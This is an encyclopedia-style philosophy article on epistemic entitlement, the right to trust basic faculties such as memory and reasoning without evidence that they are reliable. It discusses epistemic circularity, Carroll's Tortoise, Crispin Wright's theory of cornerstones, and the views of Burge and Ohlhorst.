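# Epistemic entitlement: trusting one's own reasoning without evidence that it is reliable

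## Why reasoning cannot be checked without using it

In the theory of knowledge, epistemic entitlement is the right to rely on a way of forming beliefs, such as memory or logical inference, without first having evidence that it works. People cannot test their most basic ways of forming beliefs without using them. This problem is ancient, but interest in entitlement grew from the early 1990s.

Someone who suspects that her thermometer reads two degrees high can compare it with another one, relying on her eyesight and memory but not on the suspect thermometer. Memory is harder to check independently. If she tests hers by studying twenty words and comparing what she can write down an hour later with the list, she still has to remember that this is the list she studied and what the test was meant to find out. Written notes help only up to a point, since she has to remember who wrote them and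 why. Reasoning is even harder to check independently, because the step from any test result to "my reasoning is sound" is itself reasoning.

In *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, Enoch and Schechter distinguish basic belief-forming methods from derived ones. A belief-forming method is a rule or procedure that a thinker follows to form beliefs, whether or not she could describe it. A method is basic if she uses it without relying on any other. Most methods are derived. For example, a person may trust a thermometer because she already has grounds to believe that it tracks the temperature. Their candidates for basic methods are modus ponens (from "p" and "if p then q", conclude "q"), inference to the best explanation (believing the hypothesis that best accounts for what one has observed), perception, memory, and intuitions about what is right and what is possible. They grant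 that some of these are controversial. The exact list matters little, though, because if modus ponens turns out to depend on some deeper rule, the same difficulty arises for that rule.

### Epistemic circularity

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to use reason to establish that reason is trustworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells his comparison to asking a man of doubtful honesty whether he is honest. The question is useless because he would say yes either way.

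The American philosopher William Alston named this kind of circle in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). He imagines someone who believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Checking the belief by going to look relies on sense perception again. A camera does not help, because somebody has to look at the photographs, and any chain of further instruments ends with a person reading one of them. Even a science of ecology advanced enough to locate the goldfinch by calculation, as astronomers once located Neptune, would need observation for its general laws and for the particular facts used in the calculation. Citing perception's success in predicting and controlling events is also circular, because people find out that a prediction came true by looking.

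An argument is epistemically circular when it supports the reliability of a faculty with beliefs that the same faculty supplied. Alston's track-record argument for perception is an example. Its premises have the form "at such a time this person formed the perceptual belief that p, and p was true". They cover a large sample of beliefs, of which, say, 97 per cent are true, and the conclusion is that perception is reliable. The argument is not *logically* circular, because the conclusion is not among the premises. It is epistemically circular because the person arguing has those premises only because she already trusts her senses. Creatures with some other access to the physical world could give the same argument without circularity. Alston calls a source of belief basic when every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability needs premises from that source. He thought it plausible that perception,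 memory, introspection, deduction and induction are all basic in this sense, but he did not claim to have proved it.

He allows that such arguments can support their conclusions despite being circular. If a perceptual belief is justified simply because it arises from experience in the usual way and there is no reason to doubt it, then the premises of the track-record argument are justified too, and they support the conclusion by reasonable induction. The circularity does prevent the argument from persuading someone who really doubts her senses, because she would doubt each premise as well. But the argument can still lead someone who trusts her senses in practice to believe explicitly that they are reliable.

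The trouble is how little this costs. By 1993 Alston himself was complaining, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that a crystal-ball gazer could say as much: if the ball is reliable, its record can be used to show that it is. This, he wrote, is "to offer a stone instead of bread". People who ask whether a source is reliable want to sort the trustworthy ones from the rest, and a circular track record cannot do the sorting. (Whether this easy self-support, known as bootstrapping, refutes the theories that allow it is a dispute for later.)

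### Regress, circle or stopping point

Circular reasoning is one of three possible results of asking for a reason for every belief. Suppose a man believes that the bins will be emptied tomorrow because tomorrow is Tuesday and the lorry comes on Tuesdays. We can ask why he thinks tomorrow is Tuesday, and then ask why he believes his answer, and so on. Either the reasons go on without end, or he repeats an earlier one, or he reaches something for which he has no further reason.

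Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics* describes two parties to this dispute. One held that there is no understanding at all, because nobody can go through infinitely many demonstrations or demonstrate the point where they stop. The other accepted circular demonstrations. Aristotle answered that we understand some things without demonstration. Centuries later, Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, included infinite regress, circularity and undemonstrated assumption among five "modes", patterns of argument that sceptics used to bring people to suspend judgement. His attack on assumption matters most for entitlement. He argued that if a bare assumption makes a speaker worthy of belief, an opponent who assumes the opposite is just as worthy. And if assumptions are allowed, the speaker could assume the disputed conclusion itself instead of arguing for it.

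Modern theories of justification differ over which of the three options to accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains. Infinitists such as Peter Klein, who restates the problem in *Infinitism*, accept the endless series. They point out that a finite mind can have infinitely many beliefs available to it, such as that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 1, and so on. Coherentists deny that support runs in a line and hold that it comes from how a whole set of beliefs fits together. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are in good standing without support from any other belief. The regress alone does not prove foundationalism, since it shows at most that there are proper places to stop if some belief is in good standing and the other two options fail.

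Entitlement theory holds that justification can properly stop at certain starting points, so its defenders must answer Sextus by explaining what distinguishes an entitled starting point from a bare assumption. Enoch and Schechter put the question in terms of methods. Somebody could in principle take as basic the fallacy of affirming the consequent (from "if p then q" and "q", conclude "p"), wishful thinking, or an invented rule called Inference to the Third Worst Explanation. Presumably nobody has a right to reason in these ways, and Enoch and Schechter find it very implausible that nothing explains why.

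### What the Tortoise would not do

One might hope to avoid stopping anywhere by writing everything down, the rules of inference included. Lewis Carroll's short dialogue of 1895 is the classic demonstration that this fails. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes two steps and a conclusion from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal some third thing, they equal one another.
- (B) This triangle has two sides that each equal some third thing.
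- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that, if they are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing conditional, and the Tortoise does so, provided that Achilles writes it in his notebook as (C). The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but he must accept Z only if it is true that, if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He grants that as well, and Achilles writes it down as (D). When the narrator returns some months later, the list has reached a thousand and one steps, with several million still to come.

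The Tortoise accepts every premise but never draws the conclusion, Z. Modus ponens is a permission to move from some beliefs to another, and a sentence describing that permission is only one more belief to move from. Even with that sentence added to the premises, getting to Z still requires modus ponens. A thinker who had to accept the validity of modus ponens as a premise before she could use it would never use it. Logicians were slow to see why this was interesting. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the paradox drew no responses in Carroll's lifetime, although one he had published the year before drew immediate responses.

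Alston found the same structure in perception. Suppose an experience puts a belief in good standing only if the perceiver also has good grounds to think such experiences reliable. By the same reasoning, the perceiver would need further grounds to think that the combination of the experience and those grounds is reliable. At some point, meeting a condition must be enough without further grounds for thinking it reliable. Alston asks, "But if at some point, why not at the outset?" Enoch and Schechter add that the requirement would exclude small children, who can learn things by looking, or by a simple inference to the best explanation, without being able to form any belief about methods or their reliability.

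Some methods, however, do seem to need prior support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who predicts that Fred will die soon because the "lifeline" on Fred's palm is short. Surely he needs some reason to think that palm lines are connected to length of life, even if they happen to be. The natural way to accommodate both this case and Carroll's is to require prior grounds for derived methods, such as palm reading, but not for basic ones, as Enoch and Schechter do. But Carroll's regress does not establish which methods should be exempt. Someone whose basic rule was affirming the consequent could equally argue that she cannot show her rule to be reliable before using it.

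### Warrant and its defeat

*Warrant* is whatever makes it epistemically right to hold or accept something. If a woman believes there is a dog in the neighbourhood because the people next door own one, she has warrant for her belief. She would have none if she believed it on a hunch, even if there were a dog. The philosopher Tyler Burge divides warrant into two kinds.

*Justification* is warrant that consists in having reasons or evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* gives the example of a detective who believes Smith is guilty of murder because Smith had a strong motive and Smith's fingerprints were on the weapon. She knows what her reasons are and could state them if someone challenged her.

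*Entitlement* is warrant that does not require the thinker to have evidence or reasons. The same detective believes she ate breakfast this morning because she remembers it. She is warranted in believing this even if she has no argument that her memory is generally accurate. The encyclopedia compares entitlement to the right to vote, which an adult citizen has without earning it or even knowing she has it.

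Philosophers use these terms inconsistently. Burge wrote in 1993 that entitlements "need not be understood or even accessible to the subject", but Graham and Pedersen point out in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* (2020) that he has since changed his formulation substantially. Alston, Enoch and Schechter all use "justified" for all warrant, with or without reasons.

A *defeater* is a consideration that removes or weakens a warrant one had. In an example from Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a traveller who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, then sees a black one in Australia, which counts directly against her conclusion. An *undercutting defeater* attacks the link between a belief and its basis, without showing that the belief is false. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, tells a listener that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom she regards as very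 reliable, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert may still be right by accident, but his word is no longer a good reason to believe the claim. McGrath observes that the old ground remains, since Herbert did say what he said, but it supports the belief less or not at all. Doubts about a person's memory or reasoning are mostly undercutting, because they seldom show that any particular belief is false.

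The entitlement claim is that a thinker may rely on her basic methods without evidence that they are reliable, as long as she has no defeater for that reliance.

This does not make anyone's faculties infallible. Reid's principle was that our natural faculties are "not fallacious". Alston (1985), in *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, reads this as claiming only that they yield true beliefs for the most part, with a possible exception for our awareness of our own minds. Burge's warrant is also fallible, so a person can have it for a false belief.

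Basic methods can be criticised even if they cannot be checked without using them. If a woman has evidence that she has taken a mind-altering drug, and she then seems to see a three-foot bumblebee, she is no longer entitled to trust her eyes. Criticism can also rely on the methods being criticised. Foley notes in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* that a sceptic may assume for the sake of argument that our faculties are reliable, then try to show that careful use of them produces evidence that they are unreliable. The sceptic may fail, but she does not contradict herself by trying.

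Entitlement theorists claim that a thinker may trust her reasoning without proof that it is reliable, so they can accept Foley's view that any such proof would beg the question. Foley uses Descartes as an example. Descartes held that we cannot doubt that God exists, or that God would not let what we cannot doubt be false. Even if we cannot doubt either claim, people might be made so that they cannot doubt certain falsehoods, and these two claims could be among them.

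Entitlement theorists agree on little beyond this, and they differ over what grounds the entitlement. Burge grounds it in the normal working of a competence that is in fact reliable. Fred Dretske thinks we have it because we cannot help forming certain beliefs, so even a brain in a vat, fed illusions by a computer, would have it. Enoch and Schechter appeal to projects that we ought to pursue and could not pursue otherwise, and Crispin Wright to "cornerstones", propositions that people take for granted throughout a whole region of inquiry. It also matters whether an entitlement can support knowledge or only excuses the believer from blame. When the doubt is about reasoning itself, it is unclear what removes the entitlement, since the thinker has to use reasoning to weigh that doubt. Enoch and Schechter leave open whether a justified belief that inference to the best explanation is unreliable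 would remove the warrant for using it. They also list moral intuition alongside memory and modus ponens, which raises the question of whether people may trust their moral thinking on the same basis.

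## Wright: rational trust in what inquiry presupposes

Sextus asked what separates a proper starting point from something merely assumed. The British philosopher Crispin Wright answers that anyone who inquires into anything must presuppose some propositions, and may trust them without evidence because of the role they play in inquiry. He set out the view in the first half of a two-part symposium, Wright and Davies (2004), *On Epistemic Entitlement*, and revised it ten years later. His entitlements are warrants to accept propositions that we presuppose when we use a faculty, such as "my eyes are working properly".

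Wright starts from sceptical arguments. He calls a proposition a *cornerstone* for a region of thought if one could not rationally claim warrant for any belief in that region without having warrant for the proposition. "There is a material world" looks like a cornerstone for beliefs about tables and the weather. He thinks the best sceptical arguments have two steps. The sceptic first argues that a proposition everybody accepts is a cornerstone, and then that nobody has warrant for it. If both steps succeed, nobody has warrant for any belief in the region.

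### Two routes to doubt

One route is Cartesian. Its cornerstone is that we are not cut off from reality, for instance by a long and coherent dream. Suppose a woman wants warrant for thinking that she is not dreaming. This is a factual matter, so it seems she must carry out some test. But evidence from a test is only as strong as her independent grounds for thinking that she carried it out properly. If she measures her desk at 1.75 metres, she can be no surer of the figure than she is that the tape was accurate and that she read it correctly. Similarly, she can be no surer that she is awake than she is that she performed the test and did not dream it, so she would already need warrant for thinking that she is awake before the test could give her any.

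The other route is Humean, after David Hume's doubts about induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. It needs no dream or demon. Wright sets it out in three lines:

- (I) My current experience is in all respects as if I have two hands.
- (II) I have two hands.
- (III) There is a material world.

Line I is the best evidence anyone could have for II, but it does not entail II. According to the sceptic, line I supports II only for someone who already has warrant for III. Yet the only way to get warrant for III seems to be to infer it from something like II, which would be circular.

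The same three-line pattern fits other subjects. From someone's behaviour we infer that she is in pain, and from that it follows that there are minds besides our own. From an apparent memory we infer that something happened yesterday, and from that it follows that the world did not come into being this morning with traces of a past it never had. For induction, the third line is the Uniformity Thesis, that the world abounds in natural regularities. Wright treats this thesis as the background against which observed black ravens count as evidence about other ravens. It is not a missing premise, because "all observed ravens are black" and "nature has many regularities" do not together entail that all ravens are black.

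Philosophers can resist the pattern in particular cases, for example by arguing that we perceive material objects directly and do not infer them from our experiences. But Wright thinks they cannot resist it everywhere. At any time a thinker is directly aware of only some of the things she can think about, and she must reach the rest by fallible inference. Each such inference assumes that facts of the kind she infers exist at all and that her evidence is a fair guide to them.

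Wright finds the same gap in both routes. The sceptic has shown at most that nobody can acquire *evidence* for the cornerstone. The stronger conclusion the sceptic needs, that nobody has *warrant* for it, follows only if all warrant consists in evidence. Moretti's *Problems for Wright's entitlement theory* reconstructs the sceptic's reasoning as a valid argument whose second premise Wright denies. On Wright's view, we do have independent warrant for cornerstones, but we did not get it by finding anything out, and it does not depend on evidence that experts or earlier generations gathered.

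In this reply, Wright concedes that we have no evidence for these cornerstones, and he describes the exercise as damage limitation. He also thinks the sceptic threatens our right to *claim* knowledge, not our possession of it. If knowledge consists in a reliable connection with the world, nobody could show by reflection alone that we lack it, but a conscientious person would still want to know what allows her to claim it. The gap in the sceptic's argument also doesn't prove that any unearned warrants exist, so Wright has to argue for them. He describes three kinds and sketches a fourth.

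### Crusoe and the fruit

Wright grants, at least for the sake of argument, that it is irrational to believe something without any evidence. He concludes that an entitlement must be a warrant for something other than ordinary belief, and he introduces *acceptance*, a broader attitude that includes belief. For example, a driver may treat every other motorist as a dangerous fool without believing that they all are, and a court takes a defendant's innocence for granted, whatever those present privately think. Wright needs cases in which it is rational to accept something for reasons that don't bear on whether it is true.

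His first case is Robinson Crusoe, who is starving. Crusoe has found no animals or fish, only luridly coloured fruits that he does not recognise and that the seabirds seem to leave alone. He has no reason to believe that the fruits are safe. But if they are edible, only eating them will save him, and if they are poisonous, he will be no worse off than if he had starved. Eating them is a dominant strategy, meaning that it turns out at least as well as every alternative in all cases and better in some.

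Dominance alone does not amount to acceptance. Wright takes a counterexample from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, in which an insurer at the airport offers a passenger free flight insurance in return for her postal address. Taking the offer is dominant, yet it would be odd to say that she accepts that the plane will crash. She expects it to land, and if she reasoned from the assumption that it would crash, she would not board. So Wright requires that a person who accepts something not disbelieve it, and that she be disposed to reason and act from it generally, not just in one convenient respect.

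A person is *strategically entitled* to accept a proposition P in a given context if:

- she has no sufficient reason to believe that P is untrue, and
- for the purposes of that context, acting as if she had a justified belief that P is a dominant strategy.

If the second condition holds in every context, the entitlement is absolute. Crusoe's entitlement lasts only while he needs food and has no other way of getting it, so it is not absolute.

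Wright's model for an absolute entitlement is the defence of induction that Hans Reichenbach published in 1938. We need reliable expectations about the future. If nature is uniform, induction is the most effective way to form them, and if it is not, no other method will do better. Since we have no reason to believe that nature is not uniform, we are entitled to accept that it is, and empirical science has a rational authority that reading entrails lacks. Wright does not vouch for every step of this argument, because a world can be chaotic in many ways and it is hard to be sure in advance that no other method would do better than induction in any of them.

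Even if the argument works for induction, it establishes less about perception. The corresponding argument starts from our need to find our way among material objects, so it assumes there is a material world. At most it entitles us to accept that, if there is a material world, our senses are a good guide to it. It also doesn't address someone's doubt about whether they are dreaming now, since their senses might be an excellent guide whenever they are awake.

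### What every inquiry takes for granted

Wright's second kind of entitlement comes from *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's late notes on knowledge and doubt. Wittgenstein remarks that we check the story of Napoleon, but not whether all the reports about him rest on forgery or illusion. Wright thinks every inquiry must leave some assumptions unchecked in this way. Suppose a man counts the books on a shelf and gets 26. He has taken for granted that his eyes and memory were working, that he counted correctly, and that no books appeared or vanished during the count. He could have his eyes tested, but he would have to rely on them to read the optician's report.

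A sceptic could object that the man checked none of this and so has no warrant for the answer 26. Wright replies that the demand for such checks is incoherent, because it starts a regress like the one Alston found in perception. Each check has its own presuppositions, so the checking never ends unless the man reaches firmer ground. Responsible inquiry requires him to attend only to the presuppositions he has some specific reason to worry about. He takes a risk on the rest, as a cyclist does on her steering and the road surface.

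Wright calls any such undertaking a cognitive project. In 2014 he defined it as a question together with a procedure for answering it, so that looking out of the window and reading yesterday's forecast are different projects about today's weather. A *presupposition* of a project is a proposition such that doubting it in advance would rationally commit one to doubting the competence or significance of the project. A thinker has an *entitlement of cognitive project* to a presupposition P if:

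- there is no sufficient reason to believe that P is untrue, and
- any attempt to justify P would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure than P, and so on without limit.

The project must also be indispensable, or at least valuable enough that trying and failing would be no worse than not trying. (What counts as a sufficient reason to believe P untrue becomes a hard question when the doubt is about one's own mind, and a later section takes it up.)

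### Why the attitude has to be trust

Crusoe can eat the fruit while fearing the worst, but an inquirer cannot take that attitude to her own senses. Suppose she seems to see snow and hear a gale outside, but has no view about whether her eyes and ears are working. She can work out what she ought to believe if they are. But she cannot rationally go on to believe that it is snowing, because people form beliefs in response to what they take to be good evidence, not by choice, and she has suspended judgement about whether this evidence is good. She can still put on a coat on the assumption that her senses work, but deciding to act on that assumption does not make her believe that it is snowing.

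Wright illustrates the point with a tape measure in his 2014 revision, *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*. Someone whose only tape may be wrongly marked can use its measurements provisionally, since she has nothing better. But it would be irrational for her to be confident in those measurements while keeping an open mind about whether the tape is accurate.

If the presuppositions of inquiry are to support beliefs, the inquirer's attitude to them must exclude doubt. Wright calls this attitude *trust*. Moretti explains that Wright needs the closest possible substitute for belief. Like belief, trust in a proposition commits a person to accepting its consequences and is incompatible with doubting it, but trust can be rational without evidence. The requirement also applies to induction. Someone who only acts on the assumption that nature is uniform might bet on tomorrow's sunrise, but she would not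 be in a position to expect it.

### Dice and modal intuition

If there are entitlements of cognitive project, Wright has an answer to the Cartesian sceptic. Any investigation in which a woman uses her senses presupposes that she is not dreaming. She has no reason to think this false, and any test of it would presuppose it again. The sceptic argued that no test could settle whether she is dreaming, and Wright uses the same reasoning to show that the proposition meets his second condition.

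This is a good result only if the conditions are selective. Wright tests them on a man who plans to predict the winners at Newmarket races by rolling a pair of dice for each horse and backing the highest scores. His project presupposes that the dice are a guide to the results. He is not entitled to trust them, most obviously because we have every reason to think they are no guide. Wright's deeper reason is that the second condition also fails, because anybody can compare the dice with the results using eyesight, memory and simple counting, which are more secure than the dice. If they were not more secure, we would have to call it a stand-off and suspend judgement.

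Wright then considers a faculty that nobody can check in this way. The philosopher David Lewis held that other possible worlds exist as concretely as ours but have no connection to it in space or time. Suppose someone claims to know about them through modal intuition, the capacity to judge without inference what is possible and what is necessary. We cannot visit these worlds to check her judgements. She seems to meet both conditions, because we have no reason to think her judgements unreliable as long as they are consistent, and any check would presumably use modal intuition again.

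Wright agrees that we may well be entitled to trust our basic intuitions about what is possible, but denies that we are entitled to Lewis's theory of what makes those intuitions true. Entitlement of cognitive project covers the proper working of a faculty on a given occasion, in suitable circumstances, but not any account of the facts that the faculty detects. For the same reason, it does not cover "there is a material world" or "there are other minds". Unless someone answers the Humean sceptic in another way, the problem with justifying these claims is that we have no idea how to begin, not that the checks would never end.

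The distinction stops people from acquiring a metaphysics without justifying it, but it has the awkward result that the harder a faculty is to check, the more easily it passes. The dice fail because other methods can show that they are unreliable, whereas no other method can show this of a supposed faculty whose subject matter only that faculty can reach. Wright's answer assumes that we already agree on the broad nature of the faculty and its subject matter, and he admits that he has little to offer once someone questions that.

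### A parallel in arithmetic

Reasoning in a formal theory of arithmetic presupposes that the theory is consistent, and some such theories provably cannot establish this themselves. A formal theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published a proof that a consistent formal theory cannot prove its own consistency, provided that a machine could list its axioms and that it contains a modest amount of arithmetic. The standard theory of the whole numbers, Peano arithmetic (PA), is one such theory. Con(PA) is the sentence of arithmetic that expresses PA's consistency.

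Con(PA) fits Wright's definition of a presupposition. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if PA were inconsistent, mathematicians could prove every sentence in its language, including 0 = 1. A proof in PA would then be no reason to believe anything. Someone who doubts Con(PA) therefore has to doubt the point of proving theorems in PA. A proof of Con(PA) within PA would not remove that doubt, because PA would also prove Con(PA) if it were inconsistent.

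Con(PA) plausibly meets the regress condition too. Logicians can prove it in other theories, but each of these must contain an assumption that PA cannot prove. Gödel's theorem also applies to these theories, so proving their consistency requires yet another theory.

A mathematician who accepts PA thus seems committed to a claim that PA cannot prove. Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai (2021), in *Hypatia's silence*, use Wright's theory of cognitive projects to treat such a commitment as an entitlement. Their larger question is whether the concept of truth can help justify new mathematical knowledge. Truth bears on consistency because if everything PA proves is true, then PA does not prove 0 = 1 and so is consistent. They argue that the concept can help if truth is *disquotational*, which means roughly that calling "snow is white" true is just saying that snow is white. They need a non-classical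 logic because their concept of truth also applies to sentences about truth, and in classical logic a sentence that denies its own truth would lead to contradiction.

Gödel's theorem shows that PA, if consistent, cannot prove Con(PA), so evidence for Con(PA) is missing from the first place one would look. Any entitlement to accept Con(PA) without that evidence has to come from Wright's theory, not from Gödel's theorem. But the example does show that an entitlement can be defeated even when the system cannot prove the claim it covers, because if someone derived a contradiction in PA, everyone would have sufficient reason to stop trusting it.

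### Deliberation and substance

Wright's third kind of entitlement depends on people's need to make decisions. A proposition is a *general presupposition of rational deliberation* if we can recognise by reflection alone that nobody could reach a justified and correct decision in a given context unless it were true there. According to Wright, an agent is entitled to trust any such proposition unless she has reason to think it false in her own case. She cannot put off every decision until she has evidence for the proposition, and without trusting it she could not form the reasoned beliefs that a decision needs.

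One example is limited self-knowledge. Nobody can choose sensibly between two jobs unless she can tell which of her own wishes and aims bear on the choice. The other example gives Wright a second defence of induction:

1. To choose well, an agent needs to know what would happen if she did one thing or another.
2. Claims of this kind are true because of regularities in nature.
3. So deliberation can succeed only if nature contains plenty of regularities. She has no reason to doubt that it does, and she may therefore trust that it does.
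4. Any regularity that makes a difference to what people observe also leaves inductive evidence behind, or evidence for an inference to the best explanation. Nobody knows of a more reliable sign of such regularities.
5. So it is rational for her to rely on these methods.

This defence avoids the weakest step in Reichenbach's, the claim that no other method would do better in a chaotic world. Wright needs only the claim that we know of no better way to find the regularities we are entitled to expect. Since the evidence for a regularity lies in the past, he thinks the entitlement should extend to accepting that there has been a substantial past.

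It does not extend to matter or to other minds, since a person could apparently weigh her options without thinking that the world is made of matter or that anyone else is conscious. To fill this gap, Wright suggests an *entitlement of substance*, though he calls the suggestion promissory. The idea goes back to Kant and P. F. Strawson. To think of experience as experience of an independent world, one has to be able to think of things happening unperceived, which requires some idea of where they happen and what they consist of. If thinking of experience this way is unavoidable or otherwise warranted, a thinker is entitled to the basic ontology of some coherent conception of this kind.

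Even if every step holds, the argument gives people only permission to believe in matter and space. It does not favour this belief over any other coherent view of what the world contains, and it does not mention minds. Wright asks what would then prevent an entitlement to believe in "wood spirits, ectoplasm, gods" and Lewis's worlds, but he gives no answer.

### The revisions of 2014

Wright returned to the theory a decade later, partly to clarify who has these entitlements. The 2004 paper left it unclear whether a person must first work out that her trust is rational. If so, few people besides philosophers would have any entitlements. In the later paper, Wright answers that she need not, because entitlements are like moral rights. A small child is entitled to believe what she sees, although she has no concept of a faculty or an illusion. She does not need to trust her eyesight explicitly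 either. A commitment to trust arises only when someone claims to know something and has to answer a challenge. If an adult says that a blue jay has landed on the bird feeder, she cannot dismiss the question of whether her eyes are working today. She has to say that of course they are, and her entitlement makes that a proper answer.

Wright also changed his mind about strategic entitlement. He had come to think that Reichenbach's reasoning could justify using induction but not trusting it. He now puts trust into the decision itself:

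| | Nature is uniform | Nature is haphazard |
|---|---|---|
| Trust induction | Many true and useful beliefs | Few true and useful beliefs |
| Do not trust it | Few true and useful beliefs, or many held incoherently | Few true and useful beliefs |

One objection to treating trust as a strategy is that people cannot trust at will. Wright replies that he is asking whether the trust we already have is rational, not whether we chose it rationally. If a being who could choose her attitudes would be right to choose this trust, then it is rational in us, who have it by nature or training.

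Moretti doubts that the revised argument works on the familiar view that the ultimate aim of believing is to gain truths and avoid errors. The table counts only true beliefs. In a haphazard world, a person who trusted induction would also form many false beliefs, which a more cautious person might avoid. Trust would then do worse than caution in the column for that world, so it would no longer be dominant.

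Wright sees a different weakness in the table. Imagine a demon who offers to teach a mathematician powerful new methods of proof if she can bring herself to believe Goldbach's Conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes) while nobody has a proof of it. The bargain would bring her many truths, yet something would still be wrong with her belief. She would be sacrificing one intellectual standard for the sake of a larger gain. So Wright now sets two conditions for a *real* entitlement. Trusting the proposition must promise some gain in truth or understanding, and it must not compromise any legitimate standard of inquiry. (The same paper answers the charge that such warrants are merely practical, and it revises his account of how warrant passes between cornerstones and ordinary beliefs. Both disputes come up later.)

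Wright argues that the ideal of accepting nothing without evidence is incoherent, so falling short of it is not the compromise a sceptic takes it to be. A person can fit her beliefs to her evidence only if she already has some idea of what is evidence for what, and that idea depends on things she accepts without evidence. Regretting this is like regretting that not everyone can be at the front of a queue. He grants that one could satisfy the ideal by giving up inquiry altogether, but he compares doing so to following a morality that forbids all action in case somebody gets hurt.

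This is his best argument for the general claim, and it does not depend on dominance or on anyone's practical needs. But it shows only that inquirers must trust something, so a person with very strange cornerstones could make the same argument. Wright acknowledges that he has no principle for telling genuine entitlements from prejudices and fixed ideas, and calls this perhaps the greatest remaining challenge for the theory.

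### Could anything be a cornerstone?

Ohlhorst, in *Trust Responsibly* (2024), takes up that challenge. Wright raised the worry about wood spirits only for entitlement of substance, but Ohlhorst thinks it affects the other kinds too, because bizarre methods lead to bizarre ontologies. Suppose a man tries to discover the unfulfilled wishes of his late great-grandmother, and his project presupposes that ectoplasm exists. He has to start somewhere, so is he entitled to trust that it does? Another man presupposes that he is living in a simulation and sincerely tries to discover its rules. Both men are looking for the truth, and both seem to have a claim to entitlement.

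Ohlhorst thinks the trouble with such starting points is that they are arbitrary, not that they are bizarre. A bizarre claim can be true, such as that some fish change sex several times in their lives, and a claim that isn't bizarre can be false, such as that heavy things fall faster than light ones. A belief that P is arbitrary if nothing, apart from whether P is true, makes it preferable to some incompatible alternative. If evidence cannot favour one set of cornerstones over another, and the same argument supports entitlement to every set, then a person has no reason to prefer her own and can hardly claim to be entitled to them, even if she is.

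Wright's first condition should help, since there are good reasons to think that ectoplasm does not exist. Ohlhorst denies that it can, arguing that evidence can neither support nor defeat cornerstones because they determine what counts as evidence. This seems too strong for his own example. If ectoplasm is supposed to move tables or show up in photographs, other people can test for it with their eyes and a camera, and it fails for the same reason as the dice. The man in the simulation is a harder case, because every test he might run would take place inside the simulation.

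Other philosophers have responded to the problem differently. Nikolaj Pedersen accepts that the view is somewhat generous in granting entitlements. Jochen Briesen proposes several conditions, including that no earlier project has refuted the presupposition. Under that condition, the ancient Mesopotamians were entitled to trust astrology, but we are not. Ohlhorst objects that past inquiries can exclude only a few of the endless possible alternatives. They can also be wrong, and a mistaken result might block the only project that could correct it.

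His own solution is to look at the thinker rather than the proposition. We are entitled to the presuppositions of our intellectual *virtues*, which he divides into two types. The first are fast, automatic faculties that are in fact reliable, such as recognising faces or judging distances. The second are slower, more deliberate dispositions that depend on a stable desire for the truth. We use these to choose and pursue our investigations and to monitor our automatic faculties, as when a visitor to a hall of mirrors stops trusting her sense of where things are. Marie Curie pursued her research diligently for years despite many obstacles, so she would have been entitled to its presuppositions even if it had failed. A closed-minded person who takes every fact to confirm what he already thinks has no such entitlement, even if he believes he is seeking the truth.

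Ohlhorst also uses the requirement to assess claims to extraordinary powers. If someone says she can tell at a glance whether a six-digit number is prime, or can sense the feelings of a person she can neither see nor hear, others can check whether she is right. He thinks a supposed sense of the divine can be checked too. People everywhere perceive causes and agents in much the same way, but what this sense is said to reveal tends to match the local religion, so it does not look reliable.

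Wright wanted to answer the sceptic by reflection alone, so he wanted entitlements that a person could recognise that way. This reply gives that up, because reflection cannot settle whether a faculty is reliable. Ohlhorst admits that we cannot know we have these virtues without already trusting them. He requires only that the thinker be aware, in some simple way, that the faculty is operating. A rabbit is arguably aware that it sees, so it is entitled to rely on its eyes. Most people are unaware that they favour objects on their right, so they would not be entitled to rely on that tendency even if it were reliable. Ohlhorst also accepts that some disagreement will remain, since some philosophers start from idealism and others, equally conscientious, start from materialism.

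Requiring virtue excludes careless and closed-minded people, which Wright's conditions do not, but it does less about the faculties that caused the problem. We can test the woman who claims to recognise primes because there is another way to find out which numbers are prime, and Wright's comparison with the dice already covers cases like hers. With modal intuition, we have no other way to find out the facts, so Ohlhorst's test can establish only whether people's intuitions are stable and whether they agree, and people can agree steadily about something false.

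## Burge, Dretske and Peacocke: warrant that needs no reasons

On Tyler Burge's view, a person is entitled to a belief because a reliable competence produced it. She need not know that the competence is reliable, or even have the concept of reliability. Wright wanted entitlements that a thinker could recognise by reflection, but Burge does not require this.

### Warrant from a working competence

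In his 2020 essay *Entitlement*, Burge starts from the functions of beliefs and inferences. Every belief has the function of being true, because a false belief fails as a belief, however useful it is. An inference has the function of preserving truth, which means leading from true premises to true conclusions. These functions are not biological, since a false belief might help an animal survive and a true one might get it killed.

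A lucky guess is true, but the guesser has no warrant for it. For an entitlement, Burge requires that:

- the belief comes from the person's own competence in forming beliefs of that type;
- the competence is reliable in normal conditions, and not by accident;
- it is working properly on this occasion.

Even then, a defeater can override the entitlement. The belief may also be false, because a perceptual system that is working perfectly can still err in deceptive light. Burge calls this "brute error".

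Burge argues that warrant requires reliability because warrant must contribute to knowledge. A belief from an unreliable competence cannot be knowledge. If such a belief could still have warrant, the same way of forming it could both give a person warrant and stop her from knowing, which Burge thinks is impossible. His opponents can reply that by "warrant" they mean whatever makes a belief reasonable from the thinker's own position. Burge accepts that there are such merits, such as being responsible or blameless, but denies that they are warrant.

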